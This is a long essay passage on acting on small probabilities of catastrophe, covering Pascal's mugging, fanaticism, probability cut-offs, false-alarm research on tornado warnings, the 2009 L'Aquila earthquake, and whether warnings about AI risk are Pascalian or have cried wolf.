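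Yudkowsky was worried about a formal version of Occam's razor, in which a hypothesis becomes half as probable for every extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. Adding an arbitrary digit to a number takes about 3.3 bits, so the prior falls tenfold while the number grows about tenfold, and the two changes balance. But an extra arrow takes only a few bits, so the prior falls far less than the number grows. Yudkowsky said that he would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than pay, and that he had no satisfactory solution. He feared that an AI built to calculate this way would pay, and would let such threats outweigh everything else it cared about.

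Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaced the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and offers to bring back ten times that amount the next day. Pascal puts the chance that he would at perhaps 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal replies that he is much less likely to receive 20,000 livres than 100. The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The expected gain is 100 days for the loss of one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

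*Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that a policy of never giving in to threats would deal with Yudkowsky's mugger but not with Bostrom's, who threatens nobody.

### Belief that falls as the claim grows

Pascal's first answer to the mugger was better than his last. If a listener's credence in a claim falls at least tenfold each time the claimed stakes rise tenfold, the expected value never grows and the mugger gains nothing by exaggerating. Pascal's mistake was to agree to a single credence for every possible promise, which let the mugger choose a number large enough to outweigh it.

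One good reason for belief to fall this way is that a man who is making up a story can name a billion victims as easily as a thousand, so the larger number is little evidence that more people are in danger. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* describes another reason, the "leverage penalty", and traces it to the economist Robin Hanson. If the fate of a huge number of people depends on one person's choice, hardly anyone can be that person. Before weighing the evidence, you should therefore put the chance that N others depend on you at no more than about 1 in N, which cancels out the size of the claim.

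Yudkowsky objected that someone who applied this penalty strictly would have to disbelieve the mugger even if the sky opened and the mugger showed him the people he was about to kill, because no human being could collect enough evidence to overcome a prior of 1 in 3^^^^3. This problem is small for stakes on a human scale. A president who controls nuclear weapons has ample evidence that millions of lives depend on him, even if he starts from a prior of one in several billion.

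In the bridge case, the motorist knows what happens to a car that drives off a broken bridge, so he doesn't rely on the informant for the size of the loss. Human extinction is similar, since nobody disputes that about 8 billion people are alive, and the argument is about how likely they are to die.

### Limits on value

The problem remains even when the probabilities are not in doubt. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine someone on her deathbed to whom God has given a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further swap multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them she dies that night, holding a ticket that promised 10^50,000 years and had less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working.

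Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices has one of three unattractive features. Theories they call timid reject at least one of these trades, however large the improvement. Theories they call reckless approve the whole series. The remaining theories imply that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first.

One way to be timid is to limit how good or bad anything can be. If no loss can count for more than 1,000,000 on the motorist's scale, his threshold for taking the detour never falls below 5 in a million, however large a loss the man claims.

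If there is a limit to how bad an outcome can be, further deaths hardly matter beyond some point. Suppose a billion deaths are 90% as bad as the limit, and 8 billion deaths reach it. The certain death of a billion people would then be worse than an 89% chance that everybody dies. A limit can also make distant events relevant to what we should do. Beckstead and Thomas point out that if enough good things had happened in remote galaxies, the total value of the universe might be so near the upper limit that rescuing hundreds of millions of people from poverty would be a trivial improvement.

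Even a limit on value doesn't rule out acting on very small probabilities. In another of their examples, the people of a utopia have good records of a happy past but can't quite exclude a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. If the records are true, the world is already close to the limit, and a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. It may therefore be better to help a few people in a way that works only if the conspiracy theory is true than to benefit everyone if the records are true.

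### Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off

In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) defends applying this rule however high the stakes, because people who pursue enormous prizes at tiny odds will almost certainly end up poor.

The philosopher Petra Kosonen describes several proposed cut-offs in an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because that was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, which reasonable men ignored. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, but thinks people may reasonably differ. Pascal would have kept his wallet under any of these cut-offs, though Buffon's is 200 billion times Monton's.

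A high cut-off for ignoring risks is dangerous, since a risk of 1 in 10,000 a day adds up to about 3.6% in a year. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, notes that people who ignore improbable events are also indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. A government using Buffon's cut-off would spend nothing to reduce the chance of human extinction from 1 in 20,000 to one in a billion, although the higher figure implies an expected loss of 400,000 lives.

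Monton's cut-off largely avoids that mistake, but anyone using a cut-off must still decide what counts as a single possibility. Pruss (2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between minus one and some very large number. The game is clearly worth playing, yet each particular result is improbable enough to ignore. Kosonen makes the same point about disasters. A 10% chance of a catastrophe within a century is about a 1 in 9 million chance in any particular hour, and it would be mad to ignore the risk in every hour.

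Beckstead and Thomas consider a repair that ranks the possible results and ignores only the very best and very worst, except to break ties. This deals with the game and the hours. But near the cut-off, it ranks a chance of saving one life above a very slightly smaller chance of saving 10⁸⁰ lives. Kosonen adds that someone who follows this rule can end up paying for things they could have kept for free. According to *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023), any method of deciding which improbable results to keep leads either to favouring long shots again or to circular preferences.

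### Accepting the conclusion

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that we should accept the long shots. Wilkinson imagines a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into an exotic form of computing. The research has perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson shares the intuition that the donor should save the life, but thinks that rejecting the long shots has worse implications. For instance, he argues that anyone who rejects them may have to find out how people fared in ancient Egypt before deciding whom to help today.

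He also distrusts our intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk at all. This is a good reason not to dismiss a 1% chance, but it doesn't show that a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ deserves our attention.

Monton argues that a person lives only once, and not for long enough to expect a payoff from such bets. Wilkinson replies that countless people make moral decisions, so even very unlikely bets will eventually pay off for somebody. But if 8 billion people each handed the mugger a wallet every day, at odds of one in 10 quadrillion, it would take about 3,400 years before they could expect one payment.

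The opening dialogue of Kosonen's thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), gives the clearest example of the harm in accepting every long shot. Satan offers to toss a coin. If it lands heads, he will create an astronomical number of happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, and then he will make the offer again. The chance that heads will ever come up is almost unimaginably small, but the prize is proportionally larger. Pascal accepts, knowing that humanity will almost certainly suffer for a billion years. Beckstead and Thomas add that someone this reckless must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward that is certain, as in Pascal's original wager.

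Even Wilkinson's view does not require anyone to pay the mugger. Wilkinson holds that for any fixed probability, some prize is large enough to justify the bet. But if the chance that the mugger will deliver falls as fast as the promised prize grows, the mugger can never offer a large enough prize.

Each of these theories has implications that are hard to accept, but the motorist doesn't have to choose between them. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* compares decision theories to a physical theory that works well until masses become extremely small or speeds extremely high. A 1% chance of driving into a river is well within the range where decision theories work.

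### Whether a 1% chance is Pascalian

People sometimes dismiss warnings about AI as a Pascal's mugging. The usual reply is that 1% and 10% are ordinary probabilities. The motorist's 1.6% after the man's warning is about the chance of tossing six heads in a row. Even the median superforecaster's 0.38% for extinction from AI is 38 times Buffon's cut-off. The Effective Altruism Forum's *Pascal's mugging* says that people misuse the term by applying it to any case with high stakes, whatever the probability.

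Price gives the same reply in defence of "big bang, low bar". He accepts that the slogan might prohibit almost anything if tiny probabilities counted, and says that in practice we have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the concern. But he thinks the objection does not apply to AI, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny".

A claimed 10% chance of catastrophe avoids the Pascal's mugging objection only if the listener still has a substantial credence in the catastrophe after discounting for the source. Bostrom's mugger could have said he was 99% certain to pay, and Pascal would hardly have believed him more. In the case of AI, the listener should still have a substantial credence, because he would need unusually strong grounds to give the specialists and the superforecasters almost no weight.

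Critics can answer that the tiny probability they mean is the chance that a vast future will ever exist, not the chance of extinction. Some people argue that the future could contain septillions of people, so even the slightest reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than anything else we could do. A one in a sextillion chance of securing a septillion lives is worth 1,000 lives in expectation, and the calculation has the same form as the mugger's. A high risk of extinction soon doesn't answer this objection, because it makes that long future less likely. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint without invoking magic, by appealing to plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday act will affect it.

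This is a fair criticism of the claim that reducing extinction risk outweighs everything else, but it doesn't weaken the case for precaution. At a 0.38% chance of extinction, the expected loss is about 30 million lives, counting only people now alive.

### The chance of making a difference

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the bridge will collapse under a full coach tomorrow, and a stranger offers to hold it up by magic in exchange for the motorist's wallet. The motorist should refuse, even though the risk of collapse is high, because giving up the wallet will almost certainly not save the coach. Whether we are being asked to bet on a tiny probability depends on the chance that our action changes the outcome, so a high estimate of the risk is not enough to answer the charge of Pascal's mugging.

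Suppose the chance of human extinction is 10%, and one person's lifelong effort would lower it by one part in a billion. The chance that this person makes the difference is one in 10 billion, so the expected benefit is 0.8 of a life if we count only people alive today. Wilkinson cites an estimate that a malaria charity prevents the death of a young child for every $3,710 it receives, so someone who could give even that much over a career would do more good by donating it. If we also count 10 quadrillion future people, the expected benefit of the effort rises to a million lives, but the case for it then depends almost entirely on a guess about the distant future.

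Now suppose a government can remove a tenth of the same danger. The risk falls from 10% to 9%, so the policy has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing the catastrophe, and its expected benefit is 80 million lives. Defending such a policy doesn't require an unusual theory of small probabilities, but the government does need good reason to believe that it would remove a tenth of the danger.

Individuals may still have reason to act on tiny chances of making a difference. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with only a tiny chance of hitting it. If a million systems each had a 1 in 100,000 chance, at least one would almost certainly succeed if they all fired. But if every operator used Buffon's cut-off, none would fire. She concludes that a sensible cut-off would have to account for what people can achieve together, and so would give no reason to neglect extinction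 risks that a group could reduce.

Seatbelts raise a similar problem, since one is very unlikely to save your life on any particular trip. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, finds it hard to reject long-shot efforts to prevent extinction without also rejecting seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* replies that wearing a seatbelt is a policy against a lifetime risk of about 1 in 100 of dying in a crash. That answer works well for seatbelts because the same person takes all the trips, but for the asteroid it works only if enough of the other operators fire too. A researcher who cites what thousands of people could achieve together should have some reason to think that those people are working on the problem and that one more would help.

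An effort to prevent a catastrophe can also make it more likely. People who work on AI safety disagree about which of their colleagues' projects increase the danger. If the chance that a person's work causes the catastrophe is nine-tenths of the chance that it prevents it, the net benefit falls from 0.8 of a life to 0.08. When the effect is as small as one part in a billion, hardly anyone could tell whether it was positive on net.

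### Rival warnings

The oldest objection to Pascal's wager is that other gods are possible. Yudkowsky mentions a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven. Similarly, another mugger might appear tomorrow and reward Pascal for having kept his wallet today. If we have no more reason to believe one mugger than the other, their promises cancel out.

With finite stakes, however, rival promises cancel out only if they balance almost perfectly. The claim that dropping a pencil is no riskier than holding on to it needs the same balance. A reader of Yudkowsky's post asked why refusing to pay would make the deaths more likely rather than less. Another answered that the mugger had said so, and that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. A third pointed out that this man had an obvious motive to lie. Such reasons are unlikely to balance that closely, so rival promises protect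 Pascal only if he also believes the mugger less as the claimed stakes grow.

Real warnings conflict too. Some people warn that building superintelligence could kill everyone, and others could warn that without it humanity will fail to stop some other fatal danger. If the loss is extinction on both sides, it is equally large, so we can't use "big bang, low bar" to choose between them. We have to ask how likely each danger is and how much each course of action would change that likelihood.

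Suppose a second man tells the motorist that the bridge upstream is down, and that each bridge had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being down before either man spoke. If both men are equally reliable, each bridge now has a 1.6% chance of being down and the detour is pointless. But if the second man says this every night whatever the state of the bridge, the upstream bridge's chance of being down stays at 0.1%. The expected loss from taking the detour, including its cost, is then 15, compared with 158 for driving straight on. A rival warning therefore cancels the first only if the evidence for it is about as good.

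A listener can judge a warning partly by how it changes when he resists. Bostrom's mugger raises his offer each time Pascal refuses, which suggests that he is choosing the number to get the wallet. A man who had seen a gap in the bridge would describe the same gap again. It is also easier to judge a danger if other people can examine its mechanism, and if the warning predicts something they can check before the disaster. The mugger offers no mechanism beyond magic, and Pascal can't check anything until he has paid.

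Motives matter for AI as well. The *Nature* editorial that Price criticises suggested that fear of all-powerful machines helps technology firms by attracting investment. If that is right, we should discount warnings from those firms, just as the motorist discounts a warning from a man with rooms to let. But we have much less reason to discount warnings from academics such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, whom Price cites as a leading voice among those concerned. We should also discount reassurances from firms that want to avoid regulation.

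## Repeated warnings and the cost of false alarms

So far the motorist has had to decide about one warning. If he drives the same road for years, the man at the petrol station may warn him about the bridge on 100 nights. With a 1.6% chance each time that the bridge is down, he should expect about 98 false alarms, and there is a 20% chance that all 100 are false.

If he takes the detour every time, he gives up 500 in total. If he ignores every warning, he has an 80% chance of driving into the river at some point, which is an expected loss of about 8,000. The detours are worth it, although nearly all of them turn out to be unnecessary. If he turns back every time, he gives up 400 a night, or 40,000 in total. Anyone who plans to act on many doubtful warnings therefore needs a response that gives up little each time.

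### The boy who said 5%

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy lies about a wolf until nobody believes him. In a modern version, the boy is honest and shouts that there is a 5% chance of a wolf. The villagers run out, find nothing and call him an alarmist. The next day only some of them come. On the third day nobody does, but this time there is a wolf, and it eats them.

The first two days did not show that the boy was wrong. If 5% is the right figure and the calls are independent, two calls in a row will pass without a wolf about 90% of the time, ten calls about 60% of the time (0.95^10), and twenty calls about 36% of the time.

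Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, put rough prices on the original fable. Six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 if they respond, and a wolf takes three sheep worth $200 each if they don't. Responding therefore costs $60 and could prevent a $600 loss, so it is worthwhile only if the chance of a wolf is above 10%. If the boy says the chance is 5%, the villagers should stay in bed, though they might send one man if one is enough to drive off a wolf. In the modern version they could lose their lives, so their threshold should be far lower.

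Calls that pass without a wolf are some evidence against the boy's estimate. Suppose a rival shepherd says that the chance of a wolf at each call is only 0.5%. If he is right, the chance that twenty calls pass without a wolf is 90%, compared with 36% if the boy is right. Twenty quiet calls therefore favour the rival's estimate by about 2.5 to 1.

That is weak evidence. A villager who initially trusted the boy and his rival equally would have put the chance of a wolf at 2.75%, and after twenty quiet calls he should put it at 1.8%. If his threshold for responding is 1%, he should still go. The evidence would favour the rival by 20 to 1 only after about 65 quiet calls, and a single wolf would cancel about 50 of them, because the boy thought a wolf ten times as likely as the rival did.

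The evidence is weaker still if the villagers' response keeps wolves away. If running out and shouting scares off 60% of the wolves before anyone sees them, the boy should expect a sighting on only 2% of calls and the rival on 0.2%. Twenty quiet calls then favour the rival by only 1.4 to 1. The calls also count for less if they are not independent. Twenty calls about the same fox in the same bush are closer to one test of the boy than to twenty.

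This assumes that the boy gives a number. If he shouts that there is definitely a wolf, he is proved wrong the first time there isn't one. If he says the chance is 5%, villagers who remember only the word "wolf" will still judge him as if he had claimed to be certain.

### A danger that can happen only once

In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers could in principle keep a record of the boy's calls, because most wolves would take a few sheep without destroying the village. Warnings of human extinction can't be tracked this way because nobody would survive to record the extinction.

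Even without that problem, a few quiet years are weak evidence about a danger spread over a long period. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe in the next 75 years at 10%, spread evenly, gives a 99.3% chance that the first five years will pass quietly. Someone who thinks there is no danger gives 100%. Five quiet years therefore favour the second view by only 1.007 to 1.

Time passing without the event matters more when a person has confidently predicted it by a certain date. Suppose he is 90% sure that an event will happen within 20 years and thinks it is equally likely in each of them. If ten years pass without it, his confidence should fall only to 82%, but after 18 years it should be down to 47%. He shouldn't abandon his view after the first few years, but he should be much less confident near the end.

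Some dangers also grow. If a doctor warns that a drug is lethal at some dose, and a patient takes five increasing doses without harm, he has learned that those doses were safe for him but much less about the sixth. But if the doctor had said before each of the five doses that it was the lethal one, the patient should start to doubt that the doctor knows where the limit is, or whether there is one at any dose he is likely to take.

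### Whether people stop listening

After repeated false alarms, the villagers in the fable wrongly ignore a real one. Researchers have tested whether real people do the same, mostly by studying tornado warnings in the United States. The National Weather Service counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the area while the warning is in force. By that measure, about three quarters of its tornado warnings are false alarms.

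In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter compared tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 across parts of the United States with different false alarm ratios (the share of warnings that prove false). Other things being equal, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher. False alarms and advance warning time had effects of about the same size, so Simmons and Sutter concluded that the Weather Service could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or by missing more tornadoes to avoid false alarms.

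In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people what they did when they heard a tornado warning, which casualty records don't show. They asked within a month of the event. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken any protective action. Based on their statistical model, the odds of acting were about 18% lower where a county's false alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher.

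Oddly, the same people had little idea how common false alarms were. Asked to rate their frequency from 1 to 10, nearly 65% answered 1 or 2, although in most areas more than half of all warnings were false. Their ratings did not predict how they responded to warnings and were unrelated to the county's true false alarm ratio. If false alarms were teaching people to distrust warnings, one would expect people to have noticed the false alarms. The counties may differ in some other way that the model missed, or people may learn from their neighbours to ignore sirens without counting false alarms themselves. Trainor and colleagues urge caution about the result and note that most earlier studies, including work on hurricanes and floods, had found no such effect.

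Lim, Liu and Egnoto also found no cry-wolf effect in a larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?*, which used four online surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern states in 2016. The actual share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they reported taking action. On average, people guessed that 39% of warnings were false. Those who guessed higher were slightly more likely to have acted, the opposite of what a cry-wolf effect would produce. After a false alarm, people mostly felt relief and gratitude. About 58% said it would make them more likely to listen next time, though 44% said it would make them more critical.

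What people say they would do is poor evidence of how they will respond to a real warning at night. The false alarm ratios in the survey also varied little. The county ratios averaged about 87%, and roughly 30% of the respondents lived where every recent warning had been false. When nearly everyone hears mostly false alarms, a survey can't easily show how people would respond if the ratio were much lower.

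LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) avoided some of these difficulties by running an experiment, reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. Students played a company that salts roads in winter. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and leaving a road unsalted on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty, so a player should salt whenever the chance of freezing is at least 20%. A computer recommended salting whenever the chance reached a set threshold, which was 20% for some players and 10%, 30% or 40% for others.

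Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn in which a computer advised players on when to salt roads. At the correct threshold, 29 of the computer's 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms, compared with 38 of 56 at the 10% threshold. With the nine extra false alarms, players followed the advice less, trusted it less and made worse decisions. LeClerc and Joslyn called the effect moderate and described false alarms as "a subtle contributing factor" in people's failure to heed warnings.

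The players' distrust of the computer raised their costs more than the overcautious advice itself did. Following the overcautious advice every night would have had an expected cost of about $963 a night, compared with $920 for following the correct advice. Players who got the overcautious advice and decided for themselves when to follow it averaged $1,084.

Raising the computer's threshold from 20% to 30%, which made it less cautious than it should be, had no significant effect on compliance or on the quality of decisions. Telling players the probability of frost along with the advice improved both, and worked better than giving either alone. This supports the boy's practice of giving a number, although in an earlier round of the game, players who saw a probability just high enough to justify salting salted less often than players who saw only a temperature. People may hear "20%" and think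 "probably not", which is true but doesn't settle whether they should salt.

Some false alarms should make people trust a warning less. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, a small town in Washington State where an evacuation alarm has repeatedly gone off for no reason. Each time, the mayor drives to the evacuation site and nobody joins him. One resident says she would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real, though residents may have little time to do so. A fault is about as likely to set off a siren on a safe day as on a dangerous one, so each such failure is evidence against the siren. But a forecaster who gives a 5% chance of disaster has not malfunctioned when no disaster follows.

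On balance, the evidence suggests that false alarms make people somewhat less responsive to warnings, but that the villagers' complete loss of trust after two false alarms is not typical. People who issue warnings therefore have a reason to use them sparingly, but a weaker one than the fable suggests.

### How far to raise the bar for a warning

If people respond less after false alarms, the best point at which to sound an alarm is no longer the point at which a precaution becomes worthwhile. Roulston and Smith calculated how far it shifts.

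In their simplest model, each day's forecast is equally likely to be any probability from 0 to 100%, and the forecaster issues a warning whenever it is above some threshold t. If everyone obeyed, the best t would be the cost of the precaution divided by the loss, as it is for the motorist. But in this model the fraction of people who obey is also t, so a forecaster who uses a threshold of 10% gets only 10% compliance.

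When the precaution costs almost nothing, the forecaster just wants to avert as much loss as possible. Days with a forecast above t account for a share 1 − t² of all losses, and a fraction t of people act on those days. The share of losses averted is therefore

t × (1 − t²)

This is greatest when t is 1 divided by the square root of 3, or about 58%.

| Warn when the forecast exceeds | Losses that fall on days with a warning | People who obey | Losses averted |
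|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 10% | 10% |
| 58% | 67% | 58% | 38% |
| 90% | 19% | 90% | 17% |

So a forecaster facing such people should not issue a warning when the chance of the event is 50%, even though each of them should act when it is only 1%. Roulston and Smith point out that the British weather service used a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which looks far too high unless one allows for people who stop listening.

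The 58% depends on the assumption that compliance falls in direct proportion to the threshold, a relationship nobody has measured. The tornado studies suggest that it is much weaker. In a more general version of the model, if false alarms put people off only mildly and the precaution costs 1% of the loss, the best threshold is about 30%. Using it instead of 1% halves the average cost. If the danger is rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold saves less than 5%, because forecasts are hardly ever certain enough to persuade them. This second case includes warnings of unprecedented catastrophes, so the people who issue them would gain little by waiting until they were sure.

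A higher threshold also withholds information from people who would have used it. Roulston and Smith, like Jeffrey, would therefore rather publish the probability and let people apply their own thresholds. This removes the forecaster's dilemma only if people understand that an event given a 10% chance will usually not happen.

### L'Aquila, 2009

From January 2009, a long series of small earthquakes shook L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician who was not a seismologist, believed he could predict earthquakes by measuring radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground. At the end of March he warned of a damaging earthquake at Sulmona, a town about 55 kilometres away, but none came. The authorities accused him of spreading panic and made him take his findings off the internet.

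*Decision support system for community earthquake drills* (Azarbakht and Douglas, 2022) reports that Italy's civil protection department then called a meeting of its expert commission on major risks to deal with ill-founded predictions that were worrying the public. At about the same time, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer that there was no danger because the small shocks were releasing energy, and agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. On 6 April, six days after the meeting, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 struck L'Aquila and killed 309 people.

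The officials had good reason to doubt Giuliani. Scientists had no reliable method of predicting earthquakes from radon, and his most public prediction had just failed. But the tremors had already raised the probability of a major earthquake, whether or not his warning was reliable.

Gulia, Tormann and colleagues (2016), in *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values*, calculated how much the chance of a major earthquake near L'Aquila rose before the disaster. They estimated that, in normal times, an earthquake that large would occur there about once in 1,200 years, which is a chance of about 1 in 440,000 on any given day. (They also state the daily chance as 0.002%, which is about ten times too high for that interval.) By the eve of the disaster, the increased rate of small earthquakes had raised the daily chance to about 1 in 10,000. The statement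 that there was no danger was therefore wrong on the evidence available at the time, though a major earthquake on any given day was still very unlikely.

To assess whether evacuating the city would have been right, van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010), in *When are mitigation actions warranted*, estimated the expected loss from the probability of an earthquake and the likely damage, then compared it with the cost of moving people out. They found that evacuation is "rarely cost-effective" and recommended concentrating on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil.

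Suppose, for illustration, that evacuation costs €50 per person per day and that a government will spend up to €2 million to save a life. Evacuating a person is then worth the cost if their chance of dying at home that day is above 1 in 40,000. If the chance of a major earthquake that day is 1 in 10,000, this is true only for people in buildings where the earthquake would kill more than a quarter of the occupants. The actual earthquake killed fewer than 1 in 200 of the city's roughly 70,000 inhabitants.

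Cheaper precautions pass the same test easily. If an earthquake would kill one in 20 of the people in a poorly built house, each of them had about a 1 in 200,000 chance of dying on the last night. At the same price per life, avoiding that risk was worth up to €10 per person. For that, a family could have stayed with relatives in a sounder building, or gone outside after a strong tremor and slept in the car. A magnitude 4 tremor struck a few hours before the main shock. Earthquake drills, which Azarbakht and Douglas study, are another precaution that a town can afford when the daily odds are low.

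The case against evacuation depends on the estimate of 1 in 10,000. Gulia and colleagues found that, as the main shock approached, a growing share of the small earthquakes were relatively strong, which also happens in laboratory experiments before a rock breaks. When they included this, the estimated daily probability just before the main shock rose to about 0.45%, or 1 in 220. At that probability, a short evacuation would have been worth its cost. With the invented prices, it would have made sense for anyone in a building where the earthquake would kill more than one person in 180.

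They made this calculation years afterwards, knowing where and when the earthquake had struck. Their estimate also varied about tenfold in the quiet years before the tremors began. Before a city relied on the method, someone would have to check how often it would have led to needless evacuations of other towns. Herrmann, Zechar and Wiemer (2016), in *Communicating Time-Varying Seismic Risk during an Earthquake Sequence*, applied the earlier approach to an imagined magnitude 6.6 earthquake in Basel and found that evacuating the central part of the city would be justified if a shock of magnitude 5.5 or more came first. The strongest shock at L'Aquila before the disaster had a magnitude of 4.3.

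In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. They were charged with assessing the danger carelessly and giving false reassurance, so that some people stayed indoors who would otherwise have gone out. Many people abroad thought instead that the court had punished them for failing to predict an earthquake. econlife's *The Opportunity Cost of Disaster Preparation*, written before the appeal, describes the experts as choosing to calm people rather than encourage them to prepare. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld that judgment a year later.

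The earthquake Giuliani publicly predicted was due a week before the real one and 55 kilometres away, but some people still concluded that he had been right. If a miss that large counts as a success, a forecaster with a worthless instrument can easily succeed by chance. Suppose that during the tremors he announces an earthquake somewhere in the region on one day in ten, chosen at random. When a major earthquake comes, there is a 52% chance that he gave at least one warning in the week before it. A warning in that week would then be less than twice as likely from a perfect predictor as from a guesser, even before counting the false alarms.

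His warning would be good evidence only if he gave such warnings much more often before earthquakes than at other times, and one disaster can't show that. The officials who dismissed him may have judged him correctly. Their mistake was to answer a bad prediction with a reassurance that was no better supported. They could have said that he had no way of knowing, that the risk was small but much higher than usual, and that people in old houses should take care.

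### Whether those who warn about AI have cried wolf

Critics make two versions of this charge against people who warn of an AI catastrophe. At the *New York Times*' DealBook Summit in December 2024, the investor Sarah Guo said that people had considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. The journalist Kevin Roose said at the same event that AI safety advocates had a crying wolf problem, because companies kept releasing new systems without the world ending.

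Guo's history is doubtful. Victorian doctors worried that the jolting of trains might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers in 1889 demanded that electricity companies bury their overhead wires after a lineman died on them in public. The doctors were wrong and the New Yorkers had a reasonable concern, but neither group was predicting human extinction. Some people feared extinction from the Large Hadron Collider, but nearly all physicists agreed that it was safe, whereas AI researchers have not reached a similar agreement about AI.

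The millennium bug supports the critics less than they suppose. Programmers had stored years as two digits, and many people feared that computers would fail when 1999 became 2000. Very little happened, but programmers had spent years correcting the fault, so the quiet New Year does not show that the warning was false. The comparison isn't reassuring about AI either, since the programmers knew how to fix the problem.

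Roose's version is about the warnings themselves, and the reply is that few prominent people predicted that any particular system would end the world. OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared disinformation and other misuse, not extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2023 that machines more intelligent than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call his estimate wrong until 2043.

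Some proposals for regulation give the critics better evidence. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, recommended strict requirements for a class of models starting at 10²³ computing operations in training. Meta had already released a model above that level, and it did no catastrophic harm. Defenders correctly answer that proposing regulation is not the same as predicting disaster, though the boy who cried wolf could have made a similar defence.

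A more burdensome proposal implies a higher estimate of the danger. If a model turns out to be harmless, someone who wanted to ban it has more to explain than someone who asked for an outside audit.

False alarms count more heavily against people who gave high odds of catastrophe than against those who gave low odds. Suppose that companies release six generations of models without a catastrophe. Someone who gave each generation a 5% chance of causing one would have put the chance of this outcome at 74%, and has little to retract. If a second person gave each generation a 50% chance, the outcome had a less than 2% chance by their estimate, and listeners should stop relying on their figures. Listeners shouldn't hold the second person's record against the first, though opponents of a movement usually judge it by its most alarmist members.

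It also helps to check warnings against events that fall short of catastrophe. In the forecasting tournament, the AI specialists were more worried than the superforecasters, and they predicted the pace of AI progress more accurately. This supports their view of AI progress but leaves open how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

Some warnings allow no check of either kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to say when he expects a catastrophe, because he thinks an AI system could improve itself rapidly and with little notice. He may be right not to invent a date, but without one, listeners can't count years without a catastrophe for or against him and have to judge the warning by his reasons.

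## What an analogy about a hazard can and cannot show

Premise 5 is that the hazard is like the bridge in the respects that matter. People who use the comparison rarely argue for this. They tell a story in which the right course is obvious and expect the listener to find it as obvious for a virus or a new technology. Whether the listener should depends on what the story is supposed to prove.

### How philosophers judge an analogy

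In an argument by analogy, someone notes that a less familiar case resembles a familiar one and concludes that the two are alike in some further way. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes how finding the same relations in two cases encourages people to carry other conclusions across, so that they learn quickly about the new one. They can pick up mistakes just as quickly. A hazard that nobody has met before is not yet well understood, and Easwaran, in a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, notes that people mostly use analogies on such subjects because these arguments are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones.

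The simplest test of an analogy is to count likenesses and differences. John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, there is a 90% chance that they agree in the next one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives several reasons why this fails, including that there is no fixed way to count properties and that whoever presents the argument chooses which ones to mention.

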